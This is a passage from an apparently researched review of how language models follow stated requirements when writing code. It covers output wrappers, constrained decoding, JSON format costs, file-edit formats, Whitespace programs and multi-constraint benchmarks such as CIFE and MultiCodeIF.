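A model can also state what it assumed and let the user correct it. In *AssumptionMiner*, Wu (2026) had models read a prompt and the finished code, then list every decision the prompt did not require, with a realistic alternative for each. Wu counts an assumption as implicit if it is absent from the prompt, the code behaves as if it were true, and a different choice would also have satisfied the prompt but changed the program's behaviour.

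A user might ask for two numbers in a list that add up to a target. GPT-4o's program returned the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers, and an empty list if no pair existed. Either choice could break code written for a different output. In the duplicates exercise, a note that the program keeps the original order would alert a user who wanted the values sorted.

Wu's benchmark has 180 tasks with 676 assumptions, or nearly four per task. Assumptions about data format, such as the type and structure of the result, appear in 75% of the tasks, and assumptions about valid input in 86%. GPT-4o produced the reference list of assumptions. Two developers, one of them Wu, checked the 111 entries for 30 of the tasks and rejected only two.

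The best combination of open models had an F1 score of 0.816 when an assumption only had to be in the right category, and 0.66 when its description also had to identify the same decision as the reference. F1 combines the share of reference assumptions a method finds with the share of its own entries that are right. Models missed some assumptions and invented others, such as a one-hour limit on login tokens that the code did not contain.

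Wu also tested what happens when a user changes an assumption. The system rewrote only the code it had linked to that assumption, which kept the edits small. But about one in six revised programs was no longer valid Python, mostly because another part of the code still relied on the old assumption.

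## The form of the model's reply: wrappers, JSON and file edits

Before an autograder can test a program, other software has to find the program in the model's reply. A greeting, an unexpected wrapper or a misquoted line can stop correct code from running. Prompts usually state the reply's required form, so these failures are harder to blame on missing information than a failure to print a full stop that appeared only in a hidden test.

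### Code with text around it

In *Exploring the Impact of the Output Format*, Macedo, Tian and colleagues (2024) measured how often models surround code with other text. They gave eleven open models from 2023 a set of 3,820 tasks, each of which involved translating a program from one programming language to another. They instructed the models to respond with only the code.

In a hand-labelled sample of 440 replies, 59.3% contained extra text, such as an explanation. Only 26.4% were bare source code that a compiler could accept, and the other 73.6% needed processing first. That 73.6% includes replies whose only addition was a code fence, the three backticks that mark off code in a chat window. The prompt had not mentioned fences, so 59.3% is the better measure of how often the models broke the instruction.

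A different prompt, which did not ask for code only but ended with a label such as "Python Code:", produced extra text in just 32.7% of replies. The label made code the obvious continuation. The two prompts also differed in other ways, but a prompt's layout may well influence such models more than a direct instruction does.

Macedo and colleagues then tried to extract the code automatically with a search pattern that takes everything inside the first code fence. They also wrote a prompt that included the opening fence, so the model only had to continue with code and close the fence. The table shows the share of translations that passed their test.

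| Model | Whole reply run as code | Code extracted | Prompt opens the fence, code extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 13B | 18.5% | 0% | 38.1% |
| Magicoder-S-CL 7B | 0% | 43.1% | 43.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.3% | 35.6% | 0% |
| Average of all eleven | 4.9% | 21.0% | 31.9% |

Magicoder was one of the two best translators, but it scored zero when the researchers ran its replies directly because it always added a wrapper or some text. CodeLlama rarely used a complete fence, so the search pattern found almost nothing. Mixtral started a second fence after the one that the prompt had opened, and the pattern captured only the text between them. Mixtral could clearly translate programs and write fences, but it failed because it used its usual layout instead of the one the prompt called for.

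Newer models seem much better at returning bare code. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) told five models to output only valid code, without explanations or markdown (which includes fences). The best model solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. The same pipeline rejected fenced replies in another language, so it apparently did not remove fences before running the code. Coding agents also avoid much of the problem by sending code in a tool call (a structured message to the surrounding software), separate from their explanations.

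### How constrained decoding works

Tool calls often use JSON, a text format in which programs exchange named values. A JSON schema lists the names and types that a particular message must have. This invented schema requires one field, a number called `total`, and forbids any others:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {"total": {"type": "number"}},
  "required": ["total"],
  "additionalProperties": false
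}
```

The reply `{"total": 12.5}` is valid. `{"total": "12.5"}` is not, because the quotation marks turn the number into text.

A developer can put the schema in the prompt, but the model may not follow it. With constrained decoding, software also checks each token before it is added to the reply. If we ignore optional spaces, a valid reply to this schema must start with an opening brace, so the software blocks "Here", "Sure" and the backticks of a fence. The brace must be followed by `"total":` and then a digit or a minus sign. After the first digit, the model can extend the number or close the brace, and after the closing brace it must stop.

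The blocking is called a mask. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the model has written `{"total":` and that the right value is 12.5:

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed | Probability after the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"` | 0.60 | no | 0 |
| `12` | 0.30 | yes | 0.86 |
| `13` | 0.05 | yes | 0.14 |
| `€` | 0.05 | no | 0 |

The software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and divides the others by their sum, *Z*, so that they add up to one again. For an allowed token *t*,

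*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / *Z*

Here *Z* is 0.30 + 0.05, or 0.35. Without the mask, the model would most likely have opened a quotation mark and produced text instead of the number that the mask guarantees. The mask doesn't change the relative odds of the two numbers, so `12` is still six times as likely as `13`. If the model had added up the prices wrongly and given `13` the higher probability, it would now write a correctly formatted but wrong total.

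The mask also constrains only the text of the reply, not what the code prints. A grammar for Python can prevent a missing bracket, but it can't supply the full stops that Codex and its successors left out of their programs' output in the exams. `print("The sum is", sum)` is valid Python, and the missing full stop shows up only when the program runs.

### Where the guarantee ends

Even the form is guaranteed only within limits. A reply that reaches the token limit stops there, perhaps in the middle of a field. Commercial services also accept only part of the JSON Schema language. *ExtractBench* (2026) repeated 210 data-extraction runs with the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that each service rejected some schemas. For company filings with a 369-field schema, none of the output was valid, with or without these modes.

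A schema may also leave formatting details open. JSON Schema does not specify where spaces and line breaks go, so `{"total":12.5}` and `{"total": 12.5}` are equally valid. A JSON parser ignores the extra space, but a program that compares the reply with a stored string will treat the two versions as different. Constrained-decoding libraries handle whitespace differently, and models are sensitive to these differences. In *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025), a Gemma model's accuracy on the same schema tasks ranged from 0.73 to 0.80, depending on the library.

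In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) measured form and content separately. Five models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each did 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or choosing which tools to call. Without a mask, 11 to 14 of each model's replies matched the schema, and with either of two masking libraries, all 14 did.

On the receipt, two models had written prices as text, such as `"4.98"` or `"$4.98"`. When the mask forced them to write numbers, the numbers were right. Constrained decoding can completely repair failures like these, where the model read the values correctly and only the format was wrong.

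Another task required two tool calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search call, with or without a mask. The reply was valid because the schema required only one call. A stricter schema could have required two, but the model might then have failed in another way. Llama-3.2-1B produced both calls under one of the libraries, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The reply still got full marks because the scoring checked only that the email had a body, not its content.

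The missing email is a dropped requirement about behaviour, and it remained missing under a method that removed every formatting error. For such small models, fixing the format does not fix the other errors. Fourteen tasks are too few to show how often this happens, and the larger models in the test made almost no errors with the mask on.

When a reply breaks the schema, the receiving program usually stops with an error and someone notices. A wrong value in a well-formed reply raises no error, so a developer who checks only whether replies parse will see constrained decoding as a complete success. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this failure "wrong answer, valid schema" and treats it as the main worry with small models. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scores the accuracy of the values as well as compliance with the schema.

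### Whether a required format makes the answer worse

Since 2024, several groups of researchers have reported that models reason less accurately when they must answer in a format such as JSON. If so, formatting requirements can cause errors in a reply's content as well as its form. The researchers disagree about what causes the drop in accuracy and which models it affects.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of the mask. It compared free-form answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on competition mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles. Across six open-weight models, 39 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format showed a statistically significant change. In 36 of those 39, the change was already present when the prompt asked for the format and no mask was applied. On average,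 the request lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points and the mask lowered them by another 1.6.

Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, scored no lower on average when the prompt asked for a format. GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics when a mask enforced XML, but none with JSON. Lee and colleagues treat the XML loss as a fault specific to that model.

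Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, defend the mask with a short proof. Take a correct reply *Y* that the schema allows, and let *Z*₁ to *Z*ₙ be the sums of the allowed probabilities at each of its *n* tokens. The probability of getting exactly this reply with the mask is

*P*′(*Y*) = *P*(*Y*) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₙ)

Each *Z* is at most one, so dividing by it can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged. If the model above would have written the whole correct reply 20% of the time without the mask, and the mask blocked tokens only at the step in the table, the probability rises to 0.20 / 0.35, or 57%.

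The proof assumes that the prompt and the model's reasoning are the same in both cases. A right answer in the wrong form also counts as an error, so some of the gain comes from answers that a lenient reader would have accepted anyway. The proof has little bearing on a model that has to reason inside a JSON field, where the mask applies during the reasoning.

In experiments with eleven open models, Nguyen and colleagues found that masking generally matched or beat unmasked generation when the prompt and format stayed the same. The most consistent gains came from masks that carried extra information. In one exercise, Qwen3.5-2B reasoned freely about how to join the last letters of four names, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, extracted the answer from that reasoning. The extracted answer was right 62.9% of the time, or 68.7% when a mask restricted the larger model to exactly four letters. Such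 a mask gives the model a hint, because it rules out some wrong answers as well as wrong forms.

#### Spare capacity

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that a format costs nothing until the task brings a model close to its limit. The JSON prompt in this study was long. It asked for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, an approach, a series of steps with checks, and the answer. To find out whether the length was to blame, Fan wrote another prompt that asked for the same things in ordinary prose. These are the scores on hard competition mathematics:

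| Model | Free reasoning | Same items in prose | Same items in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Sonnet was unaffected. Most of Haiku's loss came from replies that ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. This is a drawback of a wordy format, but it isn't evidence of worse reasoning. GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points when Fan gave it four times as many tokens and no reply was cut short.

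GPT-4o-mini's large loss came from requiring the list of items and JSON together. With the items in prose, it lost about nine points. In a separate run with OpenAI's plain JSON mode, which requires valid JSON but no particular fields, it also lost nine, though that loss could be due to chance. When Fan let the model reason freely and then convert its solution to JSON, it recovered 87% of what it had lost. Lee and colleagues also found that this order recovers most of the lost accuracy.

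Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points in Fan's study but gained slightly on mathematics in Lee and colleagues', so the choice of model can't explain the contradiction. Fan used harder problems, required more fields and set a token limit that many replies reached, which made the JSON task much more demanding. The average loss from "structured output" is therefore a poor guide to the effect of any particular schema.

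Fan also tested Claude Opus 4.7 on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, to see whether JSON would lower a stronger model's score near the limit of its ability. The score fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON, a difference of seven problems out of 133. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. Fan also reports that Yuan and colleagues, in a 2026 causal analysis, found that format had no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. Fan likewise found almost no effect on easy problems.

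All of these experiments used mathematics, science, logic or word puzzles. Code has an additional difficulty, because JSON stores it as a single string. Every line break inside the string becomes `\n`, and every quotation mark needs a backslash. The one-line program `print("Total:")` turns into this:

```json
{"code": "print(\"Total:\")\n"}
```

A model that writes a long file this way has to add hundreds of such marks correctly while working out the program. To avoid this problem, OpenAI's guide for developers who use its Codex models shows how to define a "freeform" tool that accepts a file edit as plain text, with an instruction not to wrap it in JSON.

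### Editing a file by quoting it

Most coding agents edit a file by sending only the change, which the surrounding software applies. Writing out the whole file again is simpler, but it is slow when only one line of a long file changes, and the agent may alter something else by accident.

In the search-and-replace method, the model quotes the text to be replaced and supplies the new text. The developer Armin Ronacher gives an example call with a file path and a list of edits, each with an `oldText` and a `newText`. The software checks the call, makes the edit and reports back. If the check fails, the model receives an error message and usually tries again.

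The quoted text must normally match the file character for character, and it must occur only once, or the software can't tell which place to change. This invented example shows both ways to fail:

```python
source = "total = 0\n\nfor p in prices:\n    total += p\n"

old = "total = 0\n    \nfor p in prices:"
print(source.count(old))       # 0
print(source.count("total"))   # 2
```

The file has an empty line between its first two instructions. In the quotation, that line contains four spaces. The two look identical on a screen, but the software finds no match and rejects the edit. The word `total` alone matches in two places.

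This is an unusually pure strict string requirement. The text to copy is normally in the model's context, so the model doesn't have to guess a teacher's preference or infer a rule from examples. A failed edit is also easy to detect, so it wastes time and tokens more often than it leaves a wrong result.

#### How often edits fail

Sweep, which sells a coding agent for the JetBrains code editors, reports in *Decreasing agentic code editing failures with output normalization* that about 13% of the agent's search-and-replace calls failed, compared with under 1% of its calls to read or search files. In 77% of the failures, the text to be replaced was not in the file.

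Much of the trouble came from whitespace rather than careless copying. Claude models tended to put spaces on otherwise empty lines, and the JetBrains editors delete such spaces when they save a file. When Claude later quoted its code as it had written it, the quotation no longer matched the file. Sweep began removing the spaces from new code before inserting it, and from the conversation history that Claude sees, and the failure rate fell to 8%. This is a company's before-and-after comparison without a control group, but the mechanism is easy to check.

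Claude kept adding the spaces to new code even after Sweep had removed them from the record, so the habit was strong. But Claude was able to leave them out, and did so when a test prompt told it to. Sweep decided against making such an instruction permanent, partly because a single pair of replies raised concern that it would make the code worse.

Some edits fail even when the quoted text is copied correctly. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) used software to convert 97 edits known to be correct into several formats and apply them. Eleven failed as search-and-replace edits, all because the quoted text occurred more than once. A model can avoid this by quoting more of the surrounding lines. It can also use a unified diff, a standard format that gives line numbers and marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. All 97 edits worked as unified diffs, but these needed 17% to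 64% more tokens than the paper's proposed method.

Line numbers work well for software that can count lines, and badly for language models. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to make the same edits in different formats. The pass rates are averages over five sets of editing tasks:

| Edit format | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Whole file | 57.1% |
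| Line numbers, changed lines only | 14.1% |
| The same, with line numbers shown in the source code | 31.1% |
| Line numbers, with three lines of context | 33.2% |
| Quoted text, as short as possible | 45.7% |
| Quoted text, with at least three lines of context | 54.4% |
| Quoted text, whole functions | 57.3% |

The model and the tasks stayed the same, so the required edit format accounted for a difference of up to 43 points. Longer quotations worked better than short ones, although they give the model more chances to miscopy a character. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the model's training on complete, well-formed code, which makes a whole function more natural to write than a few stray lines. Their software also accepted differences in spacing when it found no exact match, which would have made spacing errors less likely to cause longer quotations to fail.

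Cheng and colleagues trained this small model specially for each format. *Diff-XYZ* (2025) compared formats on existing models and found search-and-replace the most effective overall, especially for larger models. Small open models had trouble with every format.

#### Formats that models know from training

The developer Can Bölük (2026), in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, describes getting better results from 15 models by changing only the edit tool. His format, hashline, puts a short code in front of every line that the model reads. An invented file might look like this:

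```
1:f3|prices = [4.50, 8.00]
2:a7|total = sum(prices)
```

To change the second line, the model refers to `2:a7` and doesn't have to quote anything. The code `a7` is computed from the line's content, so if the file has since changed, the code no longer matches and the software rejects the edit.

According to the summary *Hashline Edit Format*, Bölük tested 16 models on 180 small repairs, such as restoring a swapped operator, and ran each test three times. Grok Code Fast 1 succeeded 6.7% of the time with a patch format and 68.3% with hashline. Since it made two thirds of the repairs with hashline, most of its failures with the patch format must have come from the format itself. Bölük invented hashline, and Grok's result is the most dramatic one. But the patch format was the worst for nearly every model, which agrees with Cheng and colleagues' findings on line-numbered diffs.

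Training can make an awkward format easy for a model. OpenAI strongly recommends its own patch tool, `apply_patch`, for Codex models because they have "been trained to excel at this diff format". Such training may also make models more error-prone with other formats. Willison (2026) quotes Ronacher's report that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes malformed their calls to the edit tool of Pi, another company's coding agent, while older Claude models did not. Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained the newer models on the edit tool of its own agent, Claude Code, and that they apply that tool's conventions to tools with different rules.

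If that is right, these models resemble Mixtral with its second fence in that they can produce the required form but fall back on a more familiar one. Ronacher is guessing about training that Anthropic has not described. Still, the stronger models did worse here, whereas a general weakness in exact formatting should shrink as models improve.

Constrained decoding can help with edits only up to a point. OpenAI's guide includes a grammar for `apply_patch` that fixes the opening and closing lines and requires each changed line to begin with a plus, a minus or a space. The grammar accepts any text after that character, so a well-formed patch can still quote a line that the file doesn't contain.

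### Programs made of spaces

The hardest requirement on the form of a reply comes from *EsoLang-Bench*, in which Sharma and Chopra gave the 80 problems to the same five models in languages that hardly anyone uses. One of these, Whitespace, consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Written with S, T and L for the three characters, a program that prints the letter A looks like this:

```
S S S T S S S S S T L    store the number 65
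T L S S                  print it as a character
L L L                    end the program
```

The first two spaces mean "store a number", and the third makes it positive. The next seven characters are 65 in binary, with a tab for each 1 and a space for each 0. All 18 characters in the real program are invisible.

GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 solved none of the 80 problems in Whitespace, a language that uses only spaces, tabs and newlines. Three worked examples in the prompt didn't help, nor did eight attempts per problem or up to five rounds of error messages from the interpreter. With the basic prompt, every program failed before it could run. The replies contained code fences, introductory sentences in English, or partial sketches of the solution in visible characters. Sharma and Chopra then explicitly told the models to use only the three whitespace characters,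 with no visible text, comments or fences, but the models still included visible text.

The five models added a fence or a greeting when asked for a Whitespace program, which they probably could not write. They did not do this for every request, since the same models could return runnable code in Python. The failure may therefore involve more than a habit of ignoring the instruction, although all five had surely seen far more fenced code than Whitespace programs.

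The results in the other languages support this reading. In Brainfuck, which has eight visible commands, most programs were valid, but the best model solved only 6.2% of the problems, all of them easy ones. If the models had left out the visible text in Whitespace, their programs would probably still have done the wrong thing. The English sentences and sketches may be what a model writes when it cannot continue the program, which would make them a symptom of that inability rather than a separate fault.

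Sharma and Chopra checked one mechanical explanation, that a model's tokenizer (the software that converts text into tokens and back) might merge or lose some of the spaces. They supplied a correct Whitespace program, and the tokenizers reproduced it exactly. This shows that the models have the necessary tokens, but not that they can choose the right ones, since copying a finished program requires no knowledge of the language.

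Two further tests would separate habit from inability. One is to ask for something trivial in the same form, such as three spaces and a tab, with nothing else in the reply. If the model adds a sentence even then, it has a problem with the form itself. The other is to mask every token that contains a visible character. This would rule out habit, so any program that still failed would show that the model did not know the language well enough.

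The models also worked without tools. An agent that can run code could write its program with the letters S, T and L and let a line of Python convert them, which would remove the formatting problem and leave the programming one:

```python
program = "SSSTSSSSSTL" + "TLSS" + "LLL"
print(program.translate(str.maketrans("STL", " \t\n")), end="")
```

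## Code written under several stated constraints

Most real requests for code contain several instructions, about the libraries to use, the errors to handle or the shape of the result. Researchers call these instructions constraints, meaning stated requirements on how code must look or behave, beyond the basic task. Tests with several constraints are the most direct way to find out whether models drop requirements in general, because the prompt states every constraint and most don't involve exact strings.

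### Chained operations in 2021

Chen and colleagues ran an early version of this test on Codex. They wrote 13 small string operations, each described in a line of English and carried out by a line of Python. Joining several descriptions made a prompt, and joining the matching lines of code made a reference solution. A three-step chain looks like this:

```python
s = s.lower()
s = s.replace(" ", "!")
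s = s[2:-2]
```

Each added step cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three. At that rate, a hypothetical pass rate of 60% on one-step problems would fall to 20% to 30% with two steps and 7% to 15% with three. The researchers point out that a human programmer who can chain two such steps can chain ten.

One of the 13 operations may have been unfair to Codex. For "remove every third character", the reference solution removes the first, fourth and seventh characters, so `abcdef` becomes `bcef`. Many programmers would return `abde`. But one ambiguous operation can explain only a little of such a steep fall.

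In another example, Codex had to add 3 to `y`, subtract 4 from both `x` and `w`, and return the product of all four numbers. It wrote this:

```python
def do_work(x, y, z, w):
    t = y + 3
    u = x - 4
    v = z * w
    return v
```

The program never subtracts 4 from `w`, and it leaves two of the four numbers out of the product. For 5, 1, 2 and 6, it returns 12 instead of 16, without an error message. Codex could clearly subtract 4, because it did so for `x`. The same model that left out full stops here dropped a requirement about behaviour that the prompt stated plainly.

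### Seven constraints per task

*CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) tested 14 models on 1,000 Python tasks with an average of seven constraints each. The constraints belong to 13 categories, such as error handling, security, documentation and performance. The models received each task and all its constraints in a single prompt and answered at temperature 0.

The benchmark has two measures of adherence. Suppose that task *i* has *k*ᵢ constraints, and that *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the program meets constraint *j* and 0 if it doesn't. Over *N* tasks,

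partial adherence = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (1/*k*ᵢ) Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ

strict adherence = (1/*N*) Σᵢ **1**[Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ = *k*ᵢ]

The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 when the program meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. A program that meets six constraints out of seven adds 0.86 to the first sum and 0 to the second.

A model can have a high partial score but only a modest strict score. If it meets each of *k* constraints independently with probability *p*, it meets all of them with probability *p*ᵏ. For *p* = 0.93 and *k* = 7, the result is 0.60. The table compares this prediction, calculated from each model's partial score, with its actual strict score.

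| Model | Partial | Strict, predicted | Strict, observed | Strict and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65.8% | 5% | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 79.4% | 20% | 35.8% | 17.2% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 82.4% | 26% | 39.3% | 15.2% |
| Granite 3.3 8B with reasoning | 84.4% | 31% | 44.9% | 20.0% |
| Phi-4 | 91.5% | 54% | 63.7% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o | 92.4% | 58% | 65.6% | 47.9% |
| o3-mini | 96.7% | 79% | 84.0% | 72.0% |

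The paper's abstract reports strict adherence of 39% to 66% for strong models with over 90% partial adherence. In the detailed results, the six models above 90% partial adherence had higher strict scores, from 59% to 84%. The 39% score belongs to a Granite model with 82% partial adherence.

GPT-4o met all the constraints on 656 tasks, but the judge rated only 479 of those programs completely correct.

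#### Scattered or clustered failures

All 14 models scored higher on the strict measure than predicted, so their broken constraints were concentrated in fewer tasks than if each constraint had been broken independently. Differences in the number of constraints per task explain little of this gap. If half the tasks had four constraints and half had ten, the prediction for GPT-4o would rise only from 58% to 59%.

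The stronger models' failures came in small clusters. If every task had seven constraints, GPT-4o broke about 0.53 per task. It broke at least one constraint in 34% of the tasks, so its failing programs broke about 1.5 each on average, and nearly half or more of them must have broken exactly one. Mixtral's failing programs broke about three each on average. A typical failing program from GPT-4o was therefore nearly complete, with one or two requirements missing, much like the exam programs that lacked only a full stop.

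Failures may cluster because a model is sometimes less reliable across all the constraints in a program, or because some replies meet none of them, perhaps after being cut short. GPT-4o's two scores would come out as observed if about 2% of its replies met no constraints and errors in the rest were independent. For Mixtral, the figure would be about 21%. Differences in task difficulty would have a similar effect.

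Gunnu and colleagues also found that strict adherence fell as the number of constraints rose, steeply for DeepSeek-Coder and less so for o3-mini. Some decline is inevitable. If a model has an independent 93% chance of meeting each constraint, however many there are, it will meet all of them 80% of the time with three constraints and 48% of the time with ten. A falling strict score therefore doesn't show that each new requirement makes the model worse at meeting the others.

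#### One model as writer and judge

GPT-4o-mini chose the relevant categories for each task, extracted the constraints already in the text, wrote new ones and helped filter the list. It then judged whether each program was correct and whether it met the constraints.

A model may write constraints that similar models tend to meet anyway. For a product inventory exercise, GPT-4o-mini added that the program should return JSON and use suitable status codes, which many programmers would do without being told. Such constraints would make the benchmark easier than one built from a demanding client's list. GPT-4o-mini also judges the code without running it, so it has to decide from reading alone whether a method is fast enough or an input check is safe.

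Two professional developers checked a sample of the judge's verdicts. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.83 between the developers and the judge and 0.84 between the two developers. This agreement supports the average scores, but small judging errors have a larger effect on strict scores. If the judge wrongly failed 2% of the constraints that programs had met, a flawless model would score only 87%. At that error rate, the judge's mistakes could account for much of o3-mini's shortfall but would leave most of GPT-4o's failures unexplained.

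#### Security, optimisation and output

Models had the most trouble with constraints on security, privacy and optimisation. They did relatively well on error handling and on input and output. The input and output category includes many requirements about form, such as returning JSON, but it also includes rules such as excluding every combination that contains the number 7. Rounding to two decimal places is classed under mathematics. The ranking suggests that output format was not especially hard, but it doesn't show separately how well models produced exact strings.

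One of the paper's examples shows both kinds of failure in one program. The program had to register website users, reject invalid email addresses and short passwords, store passwords only in scrambled form, and reply with a status and a user number. The generated code ran, but it didn't check the email address or the password, and it stored passwords as plain text. Gunnu and colleagues mark those two failures. The code also leaves the user number out of its reply and doesn't set the required status codes.

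The missing user number would probably break another program quickly, and someone would fix it. The stored passwords could go unnoticed until somebody stole them.

### One constraint at a time

*A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) introduces MultiCodeIF, in which 1,526 of the 2,021 tasks have just one constraint, so a low score on these tasks can't come from the number of constraints. Software checks many of the constraints by parsing the code, and GPT-4 Turbo judges the others. The table gives the share of constraints met by six models on average and by the models with the highest and lowest overall scores.

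| Category | Example | Average | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Use the pandas library | 73.6% | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Code context | Use a method from the given code | 71.3% | 78.3% | 60.0% |
| Exemplar | Follow the example code | 58.8% | 75.4% | 33.8% |
| Algorithm | Use dynamic programming | 54.7% | 63.0% | 42.4% |
| Scenario | Write for a programming contest | 52.3% | 71.7% | 28.3% |
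| Coding style | Use tabs for indentation | 51.8% | 58.8% | 44.2% |
| Data structure | Use a binary search tree | 49.3% | 50.3% | 41.8% |
| Interface specification | Return a list | 46.8% | 51.7% | 39.9% |
| Code quality | Make the code readable | 33.0% | 67.0% | 2.0% |

The researchers conclude that models handle explicit surface constraints better than abstract ones. The top and bottom rows fit this conclusion, but the coding style results complicate it. Indentation, naming and brace placement are clearly surface constraints, yet models met them only about half the time. They did slightly better on style than on data structures and interfaces, and much worse than on libraries and languages. The language results may be high partly because a model asked to use Python would probably have used it anyway.

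The low interface scores are suspicious, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet could surely write a function that returns a list. The check for return types is automatic, and if it requires a declared type, a correct Python function could fail, since type declarations are optional in Python. GPT-4o met 92% of the constraints in CIFE, with about seven per task, but only 62% of the single constraints here, so the scores evidently depend heavily on the choice of constraints and on the checker.

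#### Adding constraints and giving feedback

The remaining tasks have two to four constraints. In the data structure category, GPT-4o met 54.5% of the constraints when each task had one and 42.4% when each had four. This score is the share of individual constraints met, so adding constraints doesn't automatically lower it. The extra requirements may have made each constraint harder to meet, and the later constraints may also have been harder in themselves.

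GPT-4o met all four constraints in 18.8% of the tasks. If failures were independent, it would have done so in about 3%. The actual rate is probably higher because the constraints depend on one another. For example, if a task requires a stack, a particular stack operation and a limit on the stack's size, a program without a stack fails all three.

Telling the model which constraint it had broken helped considerably. On the single-constraint tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 63.0% to 71.2% after one round of feedback and to 83.4% after four. GPT-4o's rose from 62.1% to 78.6%. Claude could therefore meet the requirement in more than half of the cases it had first failed. Some of the gain may have come from the extra attempts rather than the feedback, and a run with extra attempts but no feedback would have separated the two effects.

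### Constraints that go against a habit

Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, tested whether the wording of constraints affects how often generated programs meet them. Each of 12 tasks had six constraints, written as full sentences, as short phrases or as a line of tags such as `[F]React`, which means that the program must use React. The tags shortened the constraints by 71%. In 247 runs with several combinations of models, programs met 97.2% of the constraints written as tags, 96.3% of those written as phrases and 97.0% of those written as full sentences. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between tags and sentences runs from −2.6 to +2.1 percentage points, so any effect of the wording was small.

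Programs violated counterintuitive constraints more often than others. Before the experiment, Tang had marked two constraints in each task as counterintuitive, meaning that they ruled out the approach a model would probably choose. Programs met 90.5% of these and 99.8% of the others. Of the 47 failures, 46 involved a counterintuitive constraint.

At least 200 of the 247 programs met all six constraints. Most of the failures came from two web page tasks. The prompt required CSS Modules, which keep the styling in a separate file, but models usually wrote the styling into the page itself, breaking the rule in 81% of the programs for one task and 90% for the other. The failures appear systematic because models broke this rule repeatedly and never broke most of the others.

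The models followed the output-format constraint in all 247 runs. In one web page task, it conflicted with the styling rule, because the answer had to be a single file and the rule required CSS Modules, which need a second one. The models kept to the single file and broke the styling rule. However, this format was easy to produce and probably close to what they would have done unprompted.

Tang then gave Claude Opus eight bans on common Python tools, with nine programs for each. Seven of the bans were never broken. One of these ruled out f-strings, the usual way to put values into text, so a model can give up a strong habit. The eighth banned `urllib`, a library for working with web addresses, and all nine programs broke it. They opened their connections without the library, as required, but still used it to split the address into parts:

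```python
from urllib.parse import urlparse
```

The model may have applied the ban only to the part of the library that fetches pages. Tang similarly suggests that a ban on a whole library is broader and easier to break than a ban on one way of doing things.

Tang used fixed rules instead of a model to check the code, but those rules also made mistakes. The first count had 73 failures, and corrections removed 26 of them. Some programs had failed because a banned word appeared in a comment.

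#### Developers' preferences

Mehralian, Shar and colleagues (2025) took the constraints in *CODEALIGNBENCH* from working programmers. They showed 30 developers pairs of correct programs and asked for instructions that would turn the less attractive program into the better one. The researchers sorted the instructions into three types: cosmetic (names, comments and layout), structural (the constructs a program uses) and semantic (its algorithm, speed or correctness).

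Ten models received these instructions either together with the problem or afterwards, as a request to change a finished program. These are some of the success rates in Python, most with a margin of about ten points either way:

| Model | Semantic, with the problem | Structural, with the problem | Cosmetic, with the problem | Cosmetic, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 65% | 51% | 87% |
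| GPT-5 | 77% | 90% | 55% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40% | 49% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69% | 81% | 71% | 84% |

GPT-5 scored 40 points higher than GPT-4o on semantic instructions, but only four points higher on cosmetic ones. Similarly, in the 2023 Python course, GPT-4 was far ahead of GPT-3.5 overall but barely ahead on its first attempt at complex printing. However, a cosmetic instruction in the GPT-5 comparison could ask for concise names, which requires judgement rather than exact characters. Claude's cosmetic score also rose by 17 points between versions.

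The last column suggests that the models could usually follow cosmetic instructions but did so less often while also solving a problem. Over all types of instruction, the median gain from waiting was 18 points in Python, 15 in Java and 24 in JavaScript. Part of this gain may come from the judging, because Claude Sonnet 4, which judged many of the programs, was given both the old and new versions of a changed program but only the finished version of one written from scratch. In a sample of 30 verdicts, 26 matched the researchers' own.

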